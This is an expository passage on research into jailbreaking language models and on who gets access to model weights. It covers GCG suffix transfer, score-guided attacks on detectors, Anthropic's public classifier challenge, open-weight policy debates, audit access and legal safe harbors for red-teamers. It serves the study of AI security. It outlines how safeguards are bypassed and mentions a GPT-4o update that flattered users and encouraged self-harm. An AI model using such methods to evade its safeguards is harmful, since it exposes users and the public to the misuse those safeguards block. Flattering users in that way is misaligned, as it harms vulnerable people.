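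In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level. Outsiders had shown that the system could fail, but they could not calculate how often a gradient attack on the classifiers would succeed, or retrain the model without one component to measure that component's contribution. Anthropic also used its own traffic, which nobody else could examine, to measure how often the classifiers blocked legitimate users.

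Nasr and colleagues had similar access to Model Armor, Google's proprietary detector, which they tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search received the detector's confidence score and decision after each attempt, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. A provider can make such a search harder by hiding the score.

Jain and colleagues thought researchers should pay more attention to defenses that depend on this kind of secrecy. They gave Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID as examples of systems that are secure largely because their model parameters are private. Academics working on images had considered such defenses uninteresting, on the principle that a system should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Following that principle makes a defense easier for outsiders to check, but it leaves out much of what protects a commercial chat model.

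None of the open-model tests of R2D2, SmoothLLM or TAR included a provider who could suspend the attacker's account. A researcher with a downloaded copy of Vicuna can run a search like GCG for as long as the hardware allows. A commercial provider might notice thousands of harmful requests from one account long before the search finished.

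## Who decides whether researchers get weights

In 2023, outsiders could compute gradients through a capable chat model largely because Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA and Llama 2 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models private. But suffixes developed with GCG on models derived from LLaMA also worked on those companies' products, so one company's decision to release weights could expose another company's system to attack.

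On the day the GCG paper appeared, Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that some people in the industry had criticized Meta for letting powerful AI spread with few controls. Meta answered that open release would speed up progress and help people understand the risks. Somesh Jha, a professor who also worked at Google, said that more discoveries like the GCG paper's could lead to legislation.

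### Whether open weights endanger closed models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for caution. They worried mainly about future models that might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and accepted that open release had generally done more good than harm so far. They cited GCG as evidence that releasing one model can expose weaknesses in others.

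This counts against open release only if weights help attackers find jailbreaks that work on private models and publication helps attackers more than defenders. GCG showed that weights can help attackers do this, although transfer is unreliable. Seger and colleagues wrote that the attack was developed on Vicuna and Llama 2. But the suffixes that worked on closed models came from descendants of the original LLaMA, so withholding Llama 2 would not have prevented the result.

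Seger and colleagues used five questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether publication favors attackers. The questions ask whether attackers and defenders could have gotten the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it spreads. For ordinary software, the answers usually favor publication, because attackers can often find a bug by themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the case for publication would be weaker for capable AI models, because fixes take a lot of research, tend to be partial, and may never reach people who have already downloaded a model.

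The answers are more mixed for jailbreaks of closed chat models. Attackers would have found some anyway, since Wei and colleagues broke GPT-4 and Claude without weights in the same month. Good fixes were scarce. The companies blocked the strings in the GCG paper, but Kolter sent WIRED new ones that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said his group had thousands. However, a company that runs its own service can install a fix for every user at once, so the difficulty of spreading fixes is a good reason to worry about flaws in open models but not in closed ones.

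Four days after the GCG paper appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* that people would cite the paper as an argument against open source. He called this "a terrible argument," like older arguments against open-source software. He argued that open models expose existing flaws in closed systems, and that inspecting open models is essential to learning how to harden closed ones. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, told WIRED that the GCG work showed the importance of open models for studying AI systems and their weaknesses.

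Schneier was right that the flaws already existed. A suffix that works on GPT-4 exploits a flaw in GPT-4, whatever model the attacker used to find it. It is harder to show that open models have taught companies how to harden closed ones. Researchers used open models to develop perplexity filters, SmoothLLM and circuit breakers, but stronger attacks defeated many such defenses, and outsiders can rarely tell which ideas a company has adopted. Schneier also doubted that anyone would fully secure language models against this kind of attack. If he is right, the comparison with software is weaker than he suggested, because finding a bug in a program usually leads to a patch that removes it.

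Knowing about a flaw can be useful even when nobody can fix it. A company that knows its model's refusals are unreliable can add filters or limit what the model is allowed to do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, hoped the GCG work would persuade safety researchers to focus less on aligning models and more on protecting likely targets of misuse, such as social networks.

### How much risk open weights add

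*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger open models add compared with closed models and existing technology such as web search. An analyst first describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defenses already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states the assumptions.

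Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six was the paper by Seger and colleagues, which discussed malware without comparing open models with information online or with jailbroken closed models. They emphasized that an incomplete analysis could still be correct. For fake intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk, because people could tune them to depict a specific person.

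Jailbreak transfer was not one of the seven risks. Kapoor and colleagues listed the GCG paper as a benefit of open models, which had made the research possible, while the other analysis treated it as a danger.

Their test can also be applied to transfer, by comparing it with what an attacker could do without open weights. On GPT-4, PAIR and TAP did much better than transferred GCG suffixes in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, which suggests that transfer added little. However, PAIR worked better when an open-weight model wrote its prompts. On GPT-5, Lian and colleagues' transferred attack sometimes succeeded where TAP always failed. Open weights may therefore matter more against better-defended systems, but this is only one set of experiments, and a content filter complicates the results.

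In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. President Biden had requested the study in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments and also adopted marginal risk as its standard. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

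NTIA chose to monitor the risks and prepare to respond, rather than restrict weights or accept or promote openness. The agency admitted that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. This is a weakness of waiting, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

Restrictions like those NTIA considered would not have stopped GCG either. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA included models with fewer than 10 billion in the existing technology it used as a baseline for added risk. The versions of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters are smaller than that. New rules also can't withdraw weights that have already been released, and Lian and colleagues were still using Vicuna as a surrogate in 2026.

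### Deep access without publishing weights

A company could let selected researchers examine a model without releasing it to everyone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, explains that auditors who can only send queries can't inspect gradients or activations, fine-tune the model, or test a filter separately from the model behind it.

The paper gives the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to liberal and conservative users, but may miss cases where the model panders. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

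Their evidence from transferred attacks is weaker. They wrote that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were white-box attacks transferred from an open model, citing the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues. But the suffixes in that paper hardly ever worked on Claude 2, and black-box methods did better on GPT-4. A stronger argument is that white-box and black-box access reveal different failures. For example, a person testing by hand would be very unlikely to type a GCG suffix.

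*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries show how a system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any model, and black-box access is less risky for the company than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit may not be enough.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues described several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors could send their code to the company, which would run it on the model and return the results. This would let auditors use gradients without copying the weights, but it is hard to do safely because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the company's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear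 sites. Contracts could also bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing.

Seger and colleagues suggested downloads for vetted recipients as another option, but warned that these could leak, as LLaMA had.

All these arrangements require someone to choose the researchers. Seger and colleagues worried that a company could pick a friendly auditor, and proposed independent selection and a governing body to handle research access. With open weights, nobody has to approve the research, so a group with an idea that is unfamiliar or likely to embarrass the company can start immediately.

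By 2026, companies had put only parts of this into practice. OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models, including GPT-3.5, through a service it controlled, without giving them the weights. It had also let outside testers examine GPT-4 before release. Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that publicly known audits of this kind had given outsiders black-box access and limited documentation.

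Some testers have since gotten more access. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI model before release with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. Switching off the classifiers removes one of the main obstacles to interpreting a black-box test, but it does not give testers the weights. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Anthropic had committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company and that OpenAI had pledged to match it. Such evaluators could receive deep access, but a university group with a new attack would still need an invitation.

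### A safe harbor for uninvited researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is about researchers who test closed models without an invitation. The major companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, because jailbreaking a model means asking it for things the rules forbid. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, who had led the work on PAIR and SmoothLLM, co-wrote the paper.

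"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies commit to legal protection for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and to protection from account suspension. To keep ordinary attackers from claiming to be researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

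Longpre and colleagues thought the risk of suspension was distorting research. People might delay their work, share results only with friends, or choose safer and less important problems. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it shows that these problems occurred but not how common they were.

A safe harbor would help people running attacks like PAIR, which need only the model's replies. It would not give researchers gradients or keep a model from changing during an experiment. Longpre and colleagues recognized that researchers still had to choose between closed systems, which mattered more because millions of people used them, and open models, which allowed more rigorous work.

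The proposal relied on voluntary commitments and had not become standard practice a year later. Longpre and others were still asking companies for legal safe harbors in their March 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

### Open weights in 2026

Researchers no longer depend on Meta for weights. Meta's Llama line ended in 2025 with Llama 4, and Meta replaced it in April 2026 with the closed model Muse Spark. In August it released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer.

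In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and held a public contest to find flaws in the smaller one. Google offers Gemma 4, which is also open-weight. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

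NTIA had recommended tracking how long open models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated the lag at about four months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cited older estimates of six to 12 months. Its co-authors included Seger, Bommasani and Kolter, who came from both sides of the earlier debate. They agreed that open weights allow more research and testing, and that current safeguards can't reliably prevent misuse of such models.

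Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months, so researchers can study models that are nearly as capable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, allowed independent safety research close to the frontier. But a small lag in capability doesn't mean that open and closed models refuse harmful requests equally well. Zephyr came out three months after Llama 2-Chat and complied with most harmful requests without any attack, while Llama 2-Chat refused nearly all of them. An open model could match a closed one on every capability benchmark but have had very different refusal training.

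The model is also only one part of a closed product. Suppose two companies have identical models, and an attack gets past the refusals on 60% of requests. One company releases the weights. The other keeps its weights private and adds a filter that blocks 95% of harmful replies. The attack succeeds on 60% of requests to the open model and 3% of requests to the closed product, even though the capability lag is zero. Researchers with the open weights could learn why the refusals fail, but they could not calculate the 3% without access to the filter.

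An open-weight developer can publish a filter too, but anyone running the model can switch it off. Safeguards for open models must therefore be built into the weights, which may lead developers to use different methods. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that even a successful jailbreak gets a poor answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Even where this method works, researchers learn little from it about a closed model that has the knowledge and uses refusals and filters to withhold it.

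The safeguards on closed models can also change much faster than capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, and people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper.
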